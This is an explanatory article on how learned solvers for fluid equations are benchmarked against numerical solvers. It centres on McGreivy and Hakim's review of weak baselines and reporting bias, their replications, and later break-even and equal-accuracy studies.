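# Weak baselines and overoptimism in machine learning for fluid equations

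## How a learned equation solver is compared with a numerical one

Researchers train neural networks to approximate the motion of liquids, gases and plasmas, usually to get an answer sooner than with a conventional simulation. Many papers report speedups of a hundred or a thousand times. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) disputed most of these figures. They judged that 60 of 76 papers claiming to beat a conventional method had used a weak baseline, meaning a competing method that looked slower than it needed to be.

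### Fluid equations and numerical solvers

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates a quantity to its rates of change in space and time. In a fluid the quantities are the velocity and pressure at every point, and the Navier-Stokes equations govern them. For a fluid that does not compress, they read

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{g}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0,$$

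where $\mathbf{u}$ is velocity, $p$ pressure, $\rho$ density, $\nu$ viscosity and $\mathbf{g}$ gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with its acceleration on the left and the effects of pressure, internal friction and gravity on the right. Under the second, as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it.

These equations have many solutions. The dispute is about forward problems, which narrow them to one by fixing the properties of the fluid, its state at the start (the initial condition) and its behaviour at the edges of the domain (the boundary conditions). The task is then to compute the flow at later times. In an inverse problem, the task is to infer an unknown, such as the viscosity, from measurements of a flow.

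Exact formulas for the solution rarely exist, so engineers approximate it. A numerical solver divides space into a grid, stores the velocity and pressure at each grid point or cell, and replaces the derivatives with arithmetic on neighbouring values. McGreivy, in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, likens the stored values to the pixels of a video. The solver uses the state at one moment to compute the state a short time later, then repeats. Explicit schemes, which are common, calculate each new state directly from the old one. Their time step must be short enough that the fluid crosses no more than about one cell per step, or the errors grow without limit. This restriction, called the Courant-Friedrichs-Lewy (CFL) condition, means that a finer grid also needs more time steps.

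The main families of method differ in what they store and how they treat the derivatives:

- Finite difference methods store values at grid points and approximate a derivative by the difference between neighbours. They are fast on regular grids and awkward on complicated shapes.
- Finite volume methods track how much mass, momentum and energy crosses each face of each cell. Whatever leaves one cell enters the next, so the totals stay correct, and the methods cope well with shocks (near-discontinuous jumps in pressure or density).
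- Spectral methods write the solution as a sum of smooth waves and solve for their amplitudes. A pseudo-spectral method does part of the arithmetic on a grid. For smooth flows in simple domains the error shrinks exponentially as the number of waves grows.
- Discontinuous Galerkin methods fit a separate polynomial inside each cell and allow jumps between cells. They need few cells for high accuracy but do more work in each.
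- Multigrid methods solve the large systems of simultaneous equations that some PDEs produce. They move between fine and coarse grids, so that each grid removes the errors of its own scale, and their cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknowns.

The best numerical method depends on the problem. For elliptic equations, which describe an equilibrium and include the Poisson equation for pressure, McGreivy and Hakim recommend direct factorisation for small problems and multigrid for large ones. For problems where the fluid mainly carries things along, they recommend finite volume methods of second or higher order if shocks form, and pseudo-spectral or discontinuous Galerkin methods if the solution stays smooth. They advise against first-order methods as baselines for fluid equations in general, because these methods smear the solution and need a very fine grid to be accurate.

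A preconditioner is a transformation that makes a system of equations easier to solve by iteration. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* that the choice of preconditioner alone can change the solution time by a factor of ten to a hundred. A reported speedup over "a numerical solver" therefore means little unless the reader knows which solver was used.

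### Neural operators and hybrids

A neural operator is a network that maps a whole input field, such as the current state of a flow, to a whole solution field, such as its state at a later time. To train one, researchers run a numerical solver on many different inputs and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs are close to the solver's. They can then evaluate the network once instead of running a simulation.

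Huang and Stuart (2026) describe a typical set-up in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*. They simulated 200 trajectories of a two-dimensional flow, which yielded about 10,000 pairs of states one time unit apart, and trained a network to predict the second state in each pair from the first. Their numerical solver takes between 64 and 512 steps to cover the same time unit, depending on the grid, while the network takes one. To predict further ahead, the network has to use its own output as the next input, and its errors then accumulate.

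Li and colleagues introduced the best-known design, the Fourier neural operator, in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020). Each layer breaks the field into waves, keeps the longer ones, multiplies their amplitudes by learned matrices and converts the result back into a field. It then adds the output of a local operation on the same input and applies a simple nonlinear function. Because the learned matrices apply to waves rather than grid points, the same network accepts fields at different resolutions, but this does not guarantee accuracy at resolutions absent from its training data.

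Hybrid methods keep a numerical solver but use machine learning for part of its work. A network might correct each step of a coarse simulation, or supply a first guess that an iterative solver then refines. In the second case, the numerical solver still controls the final error, so a bad guess only makes it take longer.

### Physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) needs no solved examples. In its basic form it represents the solution of one particular problem: a position and a time go in, and the velocity and pressure there come out. Training picks random points in space and time and measures how badly the output violates the equation at each. If the PDE is $\mathcal{A}u = f$, with boundary values $\mathcal{B}u = g$ and starting state $h$, the training minimises

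$$L(\theta) = \overline{\|\mathcal{A}u_\theta - f\|^2} + \overline{\|\mathcal{B}u_\theta - g\|^2} + \overline{\|u_\theta(\cdot,0) - h\|^2},$$

where $u_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$ and each bar denotes an average over sampled points. Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues (2023), in *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?*, use this form.

PINNs are slow on forward problems mainly because they have to be trained to solve each one. A trained neural operator can be reused on many later problems, but a basic PINN must be retrained when the initial state changes. Each training step also takes more computation. *Experience report of physics-informed neural networks in fluid simulations* (Chuang and Barba, 2022) explains that ordinary training needs one backward pass through the network, while a PINN for the Navier-Stokes equations needs one pass for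 the first derivatives, another for the second derivatives in the viscosity term, and a third to update the parameters. The optimiser must also reduce several errors at once, and a small remaining error can produce a very different flow.

Chuang and Barba compared a physics-informed neural network (PINN) with a finite difference simulation on the Taylor-Green vortex, a decaying pattern of eddies with a known exact solution. The simulation took less than 20 seconds on a 16 × 16 grid. The PINN trained for about 32 hours, more than 5,000 times as long, to reach the same accuracy. On flow past a cylinder, the PINN settled into a steady flow and missed the vortices that break away behind the cylinder.

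Comparisons on other equations gave similar results. Grossmann and colleagues compared PINNs with the finite element method, which assembles a solution from simple pieces on a mesh, for the Poisson, Allen-Cahn and Schrödinger equations. The PINNs did not outperform it on solution time and accuracy, although some were quicker to evaluate after training. *Solving the Elastic Wave Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, even after several hours of training, the network was markedly slower than a finite difference solver at producing the full high-resolution field at every time step. In *Beyond Data-Driven*, Labeb, Sallam and colleagues (2026), although sympathetic to PINNs, acknowledge that conventional solvers are orders of magnitude faster and more accurate on low-dimensional linear problems in simple domains. They see better prospects for PINNs in high-dimensional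 problems, complicated domains and tasks with many repeated solves.

Researchers are still developing physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). *NewPINNs* (Chandran, Makki and colleagues, 2026) puts a numerical solver inside the training loop. Its co-authors include Maziar Raissi, a developer of the original PINN. The network outputs a state, the solver advances it, and training reduces the difference between the network's state and the solver's result.

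McGreivy and Hakim left PINNs out of their main count because they considered it common knowledge that PINNs do worse than numerical solvers on forward problems, and because the literature was too large to review in full. They knew of only a few papers that reported a PINN doing better, and as far as they could tell, each had used a weak baseline or ignored the training time. The figure of 60 out of 76 therefore covers neural operators, hybrids and similar methods, for which a real speed advantage was still plausible.

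### Why a numerical solver has no single speed

The user of a numerical solver chooses the grid. A coarser grid has fewer cells and allows longer time steps, so the solver finishes sooner but with a larger error. A solver's performance is therefore a curve of run time against error, and a single run time, such as ten seconds, corresponds to one point on that curve.

The steepness of the curve depends on the method. Suppose the error is proportional to $h^q$, where $h$ is the grid spacing and $q$ is the order of the method. In $d$ space dimensions the number of cells grows as $h^{-d}$, and under the CFL condition the number of time steps grows as $h^{-1}$. If the work per cell and step stays constant, the cost of reaching an error $\varepsilon$ is

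$$C(\varepsilon) \propto h^{-(d+1)} \propto \varepsilon^{-(d+1)/q}.$$

A speed comparison is misleading when researchers generate training data on a fine grid and then time the network against the solver on that same grid, because most of the solver's runtime goes toward accuracy that the network does not deliver. McGreivy and Hakim observe that this kind of comparison could show a method to be orders of magnitude faster than itself, simply by timing it on a coarse grid against a fine one.

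### The two rules

The first rule is to compare the two solvers at equal accuracy or equal run time. To do this, researchers lower the numerical solver's resolution or number of iterations until its accuracy or run time matches the network's. Alternatively, they can show that any further reduction would make the numerical solver less accurate than the network. Similar-looking pictures of the flow are not enough, because a coarse numerical solution often looks right too.

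In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) give a procedure for choosing the numerical baseline. They coarsen the solver's grid by factors of two, four and so on, and lengthen the time step in proportion where stability depends on it. They measure each version's error against a high-accuracy reference, as they do the network's. The baseline is the version that needs the least computation among those at least as accurate as the network.

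The second rule is to compare with an efficient method for the equation. McGreivy and Hakim concede that even experienced specialists struggle to predict which method will be fastest on a given PDE, because the ranking depends on the parameters and the quality of the code. For the Navier-Stokes equations, they suggest trying finite volume, discontinuous Galerkin and, where applicable, spectral methods, and using the strongest as the baseline. A reader can check the first rule from a plot of runtime against error, but checking the second takes knowledge of numerical analysis, and two competent people may disagree about a particular case.

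McGreivy and Hakim also give advice on software and hardware, though they don't treat it as a condition of fairness. General-purpose simulation packages are slower because they are built to handle many equations robustly, while a network specialises in one narrow class of problem, so a comparison between them is likely to favour the network. The comparison can still be useful in practice. Huang and Stuart used OpenFOAM, a general-purpose package common in industry, as their baseline for the air pressure on cars. A car designer who already runs OpenFOAM would want to know that result, even if a specialised code might do better.

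Hardware complicates the comparison because neural networks run much faster on graphics processors (GPUs) than on ordinary processors (CPUs), while some numerical methods gain little from a GPU or have no GPU version. McGreivy and Hakim think that running both methods on GPUs is usually fairest, but they accept other pairings in some contexts and ask researchers to justify their choice. Zhang and colleagues run both methods on the same hardware and compare elapsed time. Huang and Stuart report CPU and GPU times separately where both exist. They also count arithmetic operations, which helps to distinguish a method that does less work from one that is fast because it suits the chip.

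These comparisons count only the time for one solve after training. Generating the data and training the model take additional time, and McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many solves are needed to make up for it.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a second-order solver for a two-dimensional flow takes 10 seconds and has an error of 0.01%. A trained network takes 0.01 seconds and has an error of 1%. The network appears 1,000 times faster, but its error is 100 times larger.

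If the numerical solver uses a grid ten times coarser, its error rises a hundredfold, to 1%, because the error of a second-order method grows as the square of the grid spacing. With 100 times fewer cells and ten times fewer time steps, its run time falls by a factor of 1,000, to 0.01 seconds. The learned solver's advantage disappears because both methods now have the same error and run time.

The correction is smaller for a fourth-order solver. If such a solver started from the same 10 seconds and 0.01% error, allowing an error of 1% would make the grid only about 3.2 times coarser. The run time would fall to roughly 0.3 seconds, and the network would still be about 30 times faster. This case is realistic, since Huang and Stuart measured an order close to four for their pseudo-spectral solver.

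The second rule can change the result again. If a different numerical method reaches 1% error in 0.001 seconds, the network that tied with the second-order solver is ten times slower than the proper baseline. These calculations also assume that the coarse grid still captures the main features of the flow. A grid too coarse to resolve the eddies will produce a larger error than the formula predicts, so a real comparison has to run the coarse solver and measure its error.

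## The case that published speedups were overstated

The figure of 60 out of 76 papers comes from a systematic review, which tries to find all the research on a question and judge it by fixed criteria. McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger numerical solvers and looked for signs that researchers in the field don't publish their failures.

### How the review counted

To find papers, they listed researchers they knew worked on machine learning and PDEs, and read the titles of everything those people had published since 2016. They also went through every paper that cited either of two well-known works. Whenever a paper qualified, they added its co-authors to the list, which grew to 258 names. When the search closed on 1 April 2023, they had 358 candidate papers, of which 82 qualified.

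The review included only papers that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related PDE and compared its speed with a numerical solver's, either directly or through a proxy such as the number of grid cells or iterations. It excluded PINNs, weather and climate models, inverse problems, and simulations that average over the smaller eddies of a turbulent flow.

Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the numerical solver, four reported doing worse and two reported similar or mixed results. McGreivy and Hakim checked the main claim of each of the 76, preferably a number from the abstract, against the rules on equal accuracy and efficient baselines. They judged that 60 papers broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 were fair. In their grading, 41 papers broke the rule on equal accuracy and 25 broke the rule on efficient baselines; six broke both.

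Specialists might dispute some of the grades for efficient baselines, but 35 of the 60 papers failed only on equal accuracy. The reviewers also passed a baseline when they were unsure about it, so they may have been lenient on the second rule. The network in a failing paper may still have been faster, but the published comparison could not establish how much faster it was, or whether it was faster at all.

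None of the 14 papers with fair comparisons reported a main speedup above fivefold, and most used machine learning to improve one component of a numerical solver. One network solved the Poisson equation for a plasma simulation about twice as fast as a multigrid-based solver. With corrections from another network, a coarse three-dimensional simulation ran four to five times faster than a comparably accurate one. By contrast, several papers with unfair comparisons claimed speedups of 10,000-fold or more, and one claimed a millionfold speedup.

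### Ten comparisons repeated

McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems in simple domains to replicate. The table gives their results. Burgers' equation is a simple model of how shocks form, and the advection equation describes how a flow carries something along. WENO is a high-order scheme designed for shocks, and direct factorisation solves a system of equations in one pass instead of by iteration.

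| Learned solver and problem | Original baseline | Reported result | Stronger baseline | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, 2D Navier-Stokes | Pseudo-spectral | Up to 1,000× faster | Discontinuous Galerkin, 7 × 7 cells | 7× faster |
| Physics-informed neural operator, 2D Navier-Stokes | Pseudo-spectral | 1,000× faster | Discontinuous Galerkin, 3 × 3 cells | 7× faster |
| Learned interpolation, 2D Navier-Stokes | Finite volume | Up to 80× faster | Pseudo-spectral | Slightly slower |
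| DeepONet, 1D advection | Finite difference, 100 cells | 24× faster | Discontinuous Galerkin, 13 cells | 10× slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet, 1D Burgers | Spectral | Up to 1,000× faster | Finite volume | 10× slower |
| Learned discretisation, 1D Burgers | WENO | 4–8× fewer unknowns | Discontinuous Galerkin | 2–4× fewer unknowns |
| Learned correction, 1D Burgers | Discontinuous Galerkin, very high order | 22–75× faster | Discontinuous Galerkin, lower order | 4–10× slower |
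| Message-passing network, 1D Burgers and wave | WENO, pseudo-spectral | Much faster | WENO, finite volume | 1,000× slower |
| Learned iterative solver, 2D Poisson | Multigrid | 2–3× faster | Direct factorisation | 1,000× slower |
| Neural Green's function, 2D Poisson | Conjugate gradient, multigrid | Up to 12× faster | Direct factorisation | 35–500× slower |

The stronger baseline beat the learned solver in seven of the ten cases. It was at least 100 times faster than the original paper's baseline in nine of the ten.

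The best-known case is the Fourier neural operator. In *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, Li and colleagues reported that the network took 0.005 seconds on a 256 × 256 grid, against 2.2 seconds for a pseudo-spectral solver. The network was thus 440 times faster, which they described in the abstract as up to three orders of magnitude. When it predicted a whole time series, its error was below 1% for a fairly viscous flow and 8% for a less viscous one. The numerical solver ran at the resolution of the training data and was far more accurate than the network. Li and colleagues did not coarsen the solver's grid to match the network's accuracy, and in their accuracy experiments they compared the network only with other learned methods.

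McGreivy and Hakim used a discontinuous Galerkin solver with 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds eight coefficients, so the solver describes a field with 392 numbers, while the 256 × 256 grid needs 65,536. The network was still faster than this solver, but only by a factor of seven. The network ran on a GPU and the solver on a laptop's CPU, so some of the remaining advantage may come from the hardware.

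The physics-informed neural operator, a later variant, was tested on an easy problem. The flow was so viscous that little fine structure survived, and the solver needed only a 3 × 3 grid to reach an error of 2–3%. The solver took 0.035 seconds, and the network was again seven times faster.

The 80-fold claim came from a more careful comparison. Kochkov, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics*, kept a finite volume solver and trained a network to estimate the velocity at the faces between cells. On two-dimensional turbulence, this hybrid matched the accuracy of the ordinary solver on a grid about ten times finer in each direction. The coarser grid cut the work by a factor of 1,000, but the network made each step about 12 times slower, which left a speedup of

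$$\frac{10^3}{12} \approx 80.$$

This satisfied the rule on equal accuracy, and McGreivy and Hakim recommend the paper's plot of accuracy against computing time as a model for others. They objected to the finite volume baseline, which Kochkov and colleagues had chosen because it handles boundaries and irregular shapes better than a spectral method does. The test flow had neither. It was smooth and filled a periodic box, where fluid leaving one side re-enters at the opposite side, and spectral methods work best on such problems.

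Four of the six authors, all at Google, then tried a spectral solver themselves. *Learning to correct spectral methods for simulating turbulent flows* (Dresdner, Kochkov and colleagues, 2022) found that a spectral solver on a 128 × 128 grid, with no machine learning, came close to the finite volume solver on a 1,024 × 1,024 grid. Changing the numerical method therefore gave most of the gain in resolution that the earlier paper obtained from a network. Adding a network to the spectral solver roughly doubled its effective resolution. That doubling could reduce computation time by at most a factor of eight, but the network was about ten times slower than the numerical step it corrected. The paper reported "little potential" for speeding up smooth, periodic two-dimensional turbulence in this way.

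McGreivy and Hakim got the same result on a GPU, where the spectral solver was more than 80 times faster than the finite volume one. This is the most convincing of the ten replications, because members of the original team reached the result too. The result also weakens Kochkov and colleagues' suggestion that speedups of 1,000 to 10,000 times might be possible in three dimensions, because they extrapolated from the finite volume baseline. Dresdner and colleagues still thought that hybrids might gain more on three-dimensional turbulence, which is less smooth and so suits spectral methods less well.

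DeepONet, a neural operator that Lu and colleagues introduced, lost its speed advantage on one of the simplest equations in the field when it was compared with a faster solver. The original finite difference solver used 100 cells and took 0.009 seconds, while a discontinuous Galerkin solver with 13 cells reached similar accuracy in 0.00006 seconds. If DeepONet was 24 times faster than the first solver, it was about six times slower than the second, which the table rounds to ten.

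In one case, a smaller advantage remained. Bar-Sinai and colleagues had trained a network to approximate derivatives on a coarse grid, and reported that it needed four to eight times fewer grid points than standard methods. This appears to be the claim that Lorena Barba, a specialist in computational fluid dynamics, had already criticised in the talk *Anti Patterns of Scientific Machine Learning to Fool the Masses*, asking how much computation the coarser grid required and which standard methods the claim referred to. For Burgers' equation, McGreivy and Hakim found that discontinuous Galerkin methods could use equally coarse grids. But those methods store several numbers per cell, so the network still needed two to four times fewer numbers in total. This row of the table compares problem size, not run time.

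The table overstates how much slower the networks are than direct factorisation in the two Poisson results. Its factors of 1,000 and of 35 to 500 match the ratio between the times the review's supplement gives for the old multigrid baselines and for direct factorisation, but the networks were faster than multigrid. Given the speedups reported in the original papers, the learned iterative solver would be several hundred times slower than direct factorisation. The neural Green's function would be about three to 40 times slower, assuming its full twelvefold speedup over multigrid.

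McGreivy and Hakim did not choose the ten papers at random, so the seven in which machine learning lost to a stronger baseline can't be used to estimate how often it would lose in the other 50 papers with weak baselines. For several of the new results, they also timed a solver on their own machine and compared it with a time published in the original paper. Differences in hardware could explain a factor of a few, but not a change from 1,000 times faster to ten times slower.

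### Results that go unreported

A literature can also mislead if researchers publish only their successes. To check for this, McGreivy and Hakim took the 400 papers that cited Kochkov and colleagues in June 2023, and kept the 232 whose abstracts described experimental results as good or bad. Of these, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative results, and none gave only negative results. They consider this an unusually high share of positive results compared with other sciences. On its own it is weak evidence, because researchers who propose a method normally work on it until it succeeds, then write it up. Papers that cite one celebrated success may also be more optimistic than the field as a whole.

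Some individual papers give clearer evidence. Bezgin and colleagues stated in their abstract that a learned scheme for shocks matched or outperformed a classical WENO scheme, but later in the paper a newer WENO scheme beat both on at least five of the six test problems. Kube and colleagues reported that a network cut the number of solver iterations in a plasma simulation by about 25%, but the first author privately told the reviewers that the total run time was significantly longer. Other papers gave run times for only some of their equations.

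McGreivy describes a similar omission of his own. As a graduate student, he tried PINNs on simple equations from plasma physics. They worked only on the easiest ones, and he presented the result only as a poster at an obscure conference.

McGreivy and Hakim base their main statistical argument on what they call a natural experiment, comparing the 76 papers that claimed a speed advantage with 60 papers that used PINNs to solve fluid equations. In every PINN paper, the researchers had measured their method's accuracy against a numerical solver they ran themselves, and McGreivy and Hakim assume the researchers knew their method was slower. The speed comparison appeared in the abstracts of 61 of the 76 papers (80%). It appeared in the abstracts of five of the 60 PINN papers (8%), and only seven mentioned it anywhere.

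Much of the gap comes from how the groups were formed. A paper could enter the first group only if it reported a speed comparison, while the PINN papers faced no such requirement. Of the seven PINN papers that did report one, five (71%) put it in the abstract. That is close to the 80% in the first group, although seven papers are too few to say much. A fair test would also count the other learned-solver papers that measured accuracy but did not report speed, which the review excluded.

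Still, 53 of the 60 PINN papers left out an important fact about their method. Whether this is reporting bias depends on what the researchers knew and why they omitted it. McGreivy and Hakim give three reasons to think the researchers knew. It was common knowledge that PINNs are slow, most of the teams were trying to make them faster, and each team had run the numerical solver and seen how long it took. The last reason is persuasive because the solver typically takes seconds or minutes, while a PINN takes hours or days.

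The appeal to common knowledge also supports a more innocent explanation. Researchers who believe all their readers know that PINNs are slow may see no need to say so, especially in a paper that compares one PINN with another. Newcomers would still get too favourable a picture, even if nobody had suppressed a disappointing result. The evidence of incomplete reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence of a motive.

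### Limits and replies

McGreivy and Hakim say their findings are evidence of reporting bias, not proof, and that other factors could have contributed. They do not know whether the same problems affect research on inverse problems, solid mechanics, quantum mechanics or equations with very many dimensions. They also warn that their estimate of how the literature would look with strong baselines and full reporting is only illustrative. The review covers nothing published after April 2023.

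Another weakness of the grading is that the people who made the argument also judged the papers. McGreivy applied both rules to every paper, and Hakim designed the strong baselines and assessed which methods were efficient for each equation. But they published their lists of papers, an explanation for every grade, and the code for the replications, so a critic can dispute the result case by case.

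The reviewers also emailed the papers' authors and invited corrections. They received fifteen replies, covering 23 papers. Seven respondents agreed and offered suggestions, six disagreed, and two supplied further information. In response, the reviewers changed six entries in the main table and one in the table of replications. Brandstetter and colleagues, who developed the message-passing network, also posted a revised version of their paper after corresponding with the reviewers. The reviewers received no reply about most of the papers, which does not imply agreement.

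### Reactions and origin

McGreivy quotes two prominent researchers who welcomed the review. One of them, Barba, called it "solid evidence supporting our concerns" about hype in the field. She had already co-written the report on the failures of PINNs with Chuang, and in her *Anti Patterns* talk she had complained of poor baselines, undisclosed training compute and unpublished failures.

The other was Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research. He called the paper "a nice summary of why I moved on" from machine learning for PDEs to weather prediction and climate modelling. His agreement carries more weight because he co-wrote both the 80-fold claim and the follow-up that undercut it. Johannes Brandstetter was more optimistic and expected better results on complex industrial problems.

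In a 2022 abstract for an American Physical Society conference, *In Computational Physics, Machine Learning Research is a Speculative Bubble*, McGreivy and Hakim wrote that all of the most impressive and most highly cited results used either a baseline that was not state of the art or no baseline at all. They reached this main conclusion before they finished collecting papers for their review, which is one more reason to check their grades. The completed review is more measured. It credits 14 of the 76 papers with a fair comparison, including the third most cited, which describes a network for real-time graphics by Tompson and colleagues.

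## The case that learned solvers have a real advantage

One objection to the 2024 review is that it judged learned solvers on problems where they had little to offer. Most of the replicated test cases were small flows in simple domains, which a good numerical solver handles in a fraction of a second. Researchers use them because the training data take little computation to generate, not because these problems need a faster solver. In industry, one simulation can occupy hundreds of processor cores for an hour or more, and an engineer may need thousands of simulations for slightly different shapes or operating conditions. A network could then save more computing time than its training took, even if that training was lengthy. It might not need to be very accurate if the engineer only wants to discard bad designs before running full simulations of the good ones.

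Johannes Brandstetter replied to the review in the same journal with a two-page comment, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), in which he calls for better test problems. He has a stake in the matter because his team's message-passing network was among the ten methods replicated, and he co-founded a company that develops learned simulators for industry.

A learned solver has a real advantage only if it is still faster than a numerical solver at the same error, and if users run enough solves for the time saved to exceed the training time. Researchers tested both conditions in 2026.

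### Run time at equal accuracy

Huang and Stuart tested the first claim under conditions that favour the network, because they did not count the computation needed for data and training. Stuart co-wrote the original Fourier neural operator paper, so he has no obvious motive to be hard on the method. They trained a modified Fourier neural operator on three problems. In all three, the network was faster at low to moderate accuracy and the numerical solver was the better choice at high accuracy, but the reasons for the network's speed differed.

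One problem was Darcy flow, the slow seepage of a fluid through porous rock. The rock is a random patchwork of two materials, one ten times as permeable as the other, and the task is to find the pressure $u$ from the permeability $a$:

$$-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u) = 1, \qquad u = 0 \text{ at the edges}.$$

The baseline was a finite element method with multigrid, a strong choice for this kind of equation. At equal error, it needed far fewer arithmetic operations than the network, but the network still finished slightly sooner on a CPU and was about ten times faster again on a GPU. The network mostly performs dense matrix operations, which modern chips carry out efficiently. For example, Zhang and colleagues recorded about 90 times as many operations per second for a Fourier-type network as for a spectral solver on the same GPU, although they warn that the profiler may have missed some of the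 solver's operations.

The Darcy result is the least convincing of the three because the multigrid solver ran on a single CPU core. Multigrid can run in parallel on many cores, so a comparison between one core and a whole GPU reflects the difference in hardware more than the difference in methods.

The network's accuracy on Darcy flow also levelled off. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 training examples reduced the error from 0.92% to 0.49%, and at the fitted rate, halving the error takes about ten times as much data. A much larger network only reduced it to 0.47%. Users of the finite element solver can keep refining the grid and know roughly how much more computation each gain in accuracy will take.

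The second problem was a chaotic two-dimensional Navier-Stokes flow in a periodic box, with a pseudo-spectral solver as the baseline. Huang and Stuart timed both methods on both kinds of chip, and the network was about ten times faster on each. It gained time by replacing the solver's many short time steps with one long one, and had no clear advantage in arithmetic. A solver must finish each step before starting the next, so a GPU's thousands of processing units cannot work on different steps at once.

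This agrees fairly well with the factor of seven that McGreivy and Hakim found for the original Fourier neural operator, and it suggests that their remaining gap was not due only to hardware. The result also held when Huang and Stuart tried two other time-stepping schemes. But the comparison is for one flow at a time. An engineer with many cases to run can keep the GPU busy by solving them side by side, which would reduce the network's advantage.

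Long predictions remained difficult. When the network predicted 30 time units from the starting state alone, its error averaged around 1% but grew as the prediction went on. Training it on two or three consecutive steps slowed this growth but did not stop it.

The third problem, the air pressure on the surface of a car, is closest to what the defenders have in mind. OpenFOAM computes the averaged flow throughout the air around the car, repeating the calculation until the result settles. The network predicts the surface pressure directly from the car's shape, without computing the surrounding flow or repeating the calculation. The network's average error was between 12.0% and 13.5%. OpenFOAM reached 12.1% with a mesh of 22 million cells, after 31 minutes on 256 cores. With a mesh of 3 million cells, its error was 18.2%, and it still took 15 minutes on 32 cores.

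These error figures are not directly comparable, because Huang and Stuart measured them against different reference solutions. For the network, they used pressure fields from DrivAerNet++, a public collection of 8,000 simulated car designs that also supplied the training data. For OpenFOAM, they ran their own longer simulations of six cars on the finest mesh. OpenFOAM's 12.1% is therefore the difference between a shorter and a longer run on the same mesh, and excludes any error due to the mesh itself. The network's 12% includes any noise in the public data. Huang and Stuart also left out the time needed to build meshes, which probably favors OpenFOAM, since it needs a mesh of the surrounding air and the network does not. The network's speed advantage is too large for these differences to eliminate, but the two methods are only approximately equal in accuracy.

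A designer would also worry that the network did much worse on some cars than on average, and worst on a tall vehicle with strong pressure changes over the hood. Because the network predicts only the surface pressure, the designer can't check its answer by substituting it into the flow equations.

### Counting the cost of training

Suppose a team spends $B$ seconds of computing time on data and training, after which the network takes $c_L$ seconds per solve. The total for $N$ solves is $B + c_L N$. A numerical solver with the same error takes $c_N$ seconds per solve and needs no training, so its total is $c_N N$. The totals are equal at

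$$N^* = \frac{B}{c_N - c_L}.$$

This is the break-even number. If $c_L$ is at least as large as $c_N$, the network never makes up for its training. The break-even number builds on a formula by McGreivy and Hakim. Zhang and colleagues used the number to evaluate learned solvers in 2026 and, as far as they know, were the first to do so.

In the original Fourier neural operator paper, Li and colleagues used their network 30,000 times to infer the starting state of a flow, the kind of repeated task that should favour a learned solver. Huang and colleagues (a different Huang from Stuart's co-author) worked out the total time. Data generation and training took about 12 hours, while the numerical solver would have needed a little over 18 hours for the whole task. The network's 440-fold speedup per solve therefore became a 1.5-fold speedup overall, and even that is relative to the slow baseline.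 If the network's advantage over a solver of matched accuracy is sevenfold for this flow, as it was in the replication, that solver would have finished all 30,000 solves in under 20 minutes.

When the numerical solve is cheap, no improvement to the network can help much. Zhang and colleagues' solver takes 0.0435 seconds to compute a simple periodic Navier-Stokes flow at full accuracy. With a budget of 1,000 seconds for data and training, a network that ran instantly would still need

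$$\frac{1000}{0.0435} \approx 23{,}000$$

solves to break even. The real number is higher, since the network does take some time and the matched solver can run at lower accuracy. The best model at that budget needed about 28,000.

If generating each training example takes at least as much compute as a matched numerical solve, the network must also perform more solves than it had examples before it saves any compute. Huang and Stuart trained their car model on 4,000 simulations. A company that had to run these itself could not save compute before its 4,000th new design, though one that used public data would not need to run them.

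Zhang and colleagues accept that the break-even number matters less when an answer is needed in real time, and they cite *Fluid intelligence* (2025), by Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, on this point. In such cases a faster network can be worth training even if that takes considerable computation, because a slower method is of no use.

### Eight models on four problems

Zhang and colleagues measured break-even numbers for eight models. They trained four from scratch: FFNO (a later version of the Fourier neural operator), EddyFormer, DPOT and DISCO. For the other four, three sizes of Poseidon and one of HalfWalrus, they took models that other teams had already trained on a broad range of simulations and adapted them to each task.

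Three of the four test problems were simple periodic ones: Navier-Stokes, the chaotic Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, and Gray-Scott, a model of reacting chemicals. The fourth, BreakFlow, was two-dimensional flow past randomly placed rectangles. The table gives the break-even numbers at the largest training budgets, which were 64,000 seconds for the periodic problems and 420,000 seconds for BreakFlow.

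| | Navier-Stokes | Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | Gray-Scott | BreakFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-accuracy numerical solve | 0.04 s | 0.07 s | 0.48 s | 137 s |
| FFNO | 1.6 million | 7.3 million | 396,000 | 3,068 |
| EddyFormer | 2.6 million | never | 188,000 | 5,227 |
| DPOT | 2.7 million | 5.3 million | 2.8 million | 3,483 |
| DISCO | 45 million | never | never | 28,068 |
| Poseidon, three sizes | 1.5 million | 2.7–2.8 million | 136,000–138,000 | about 3,480 |
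| HalfWalrus | 1.6 million | never | never | 5,321 |

Most models broke even on BreakFlow after a few thousand solves, which is a realistic number for a design study. On the periodic Navier-Stokes flow they needed hundreds of times as many. Smaller training budgets reduce the number of solves needed there, but they also reduce accuracy. With a 1,000-second budget, the smallest Poseidon model broke even after 28,000 solves and had an error of 0.6%, compared with 0.01% at the largest budget.

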